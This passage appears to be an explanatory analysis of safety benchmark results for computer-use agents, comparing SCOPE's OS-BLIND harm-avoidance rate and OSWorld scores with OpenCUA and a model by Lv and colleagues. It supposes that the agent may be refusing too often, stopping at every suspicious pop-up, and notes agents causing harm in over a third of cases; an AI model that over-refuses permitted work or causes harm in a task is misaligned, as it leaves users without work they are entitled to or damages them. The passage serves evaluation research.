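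The 64.3% is the share of OS-BLIND cases in which the agent avoided harm, so harm still occurred in more than a third. OS-BLIND tests a wider set of risky situations than prompt injection, so the figure is not a rate of resistance to prompt injection. An agent gets credit whether it refuses or fails by accident. Accidental failure probably explains little here, since a weak agent can still score badly on safety. OpenCUA's 7-billion-parameter model completed only 28.9% of OSWorld tasks, yet it avoided harm in just 1.7% of OS-BLIND cases.

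Refusal is the more likely explanation. SCOPE's OSWorld score rose, so it did not start refusing ordinary work in general. But OSWorld has few hazards, and OS-BLIND doesn't measure whether the agent could have finished the job safely. An agent could therefore do well on both tests even if it stopped at every suspicious pop-up, which would make it tiresome to use.

It is also uncertain how much safety training reduces capability. Lv and colleagues brought the same starting model to 68.7% on OSWorld without any safety training. But they also generated far more tasks and used about three times as many for reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to safety training. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same tasks and computing time, then test both agents against people who keep changing their attacks.
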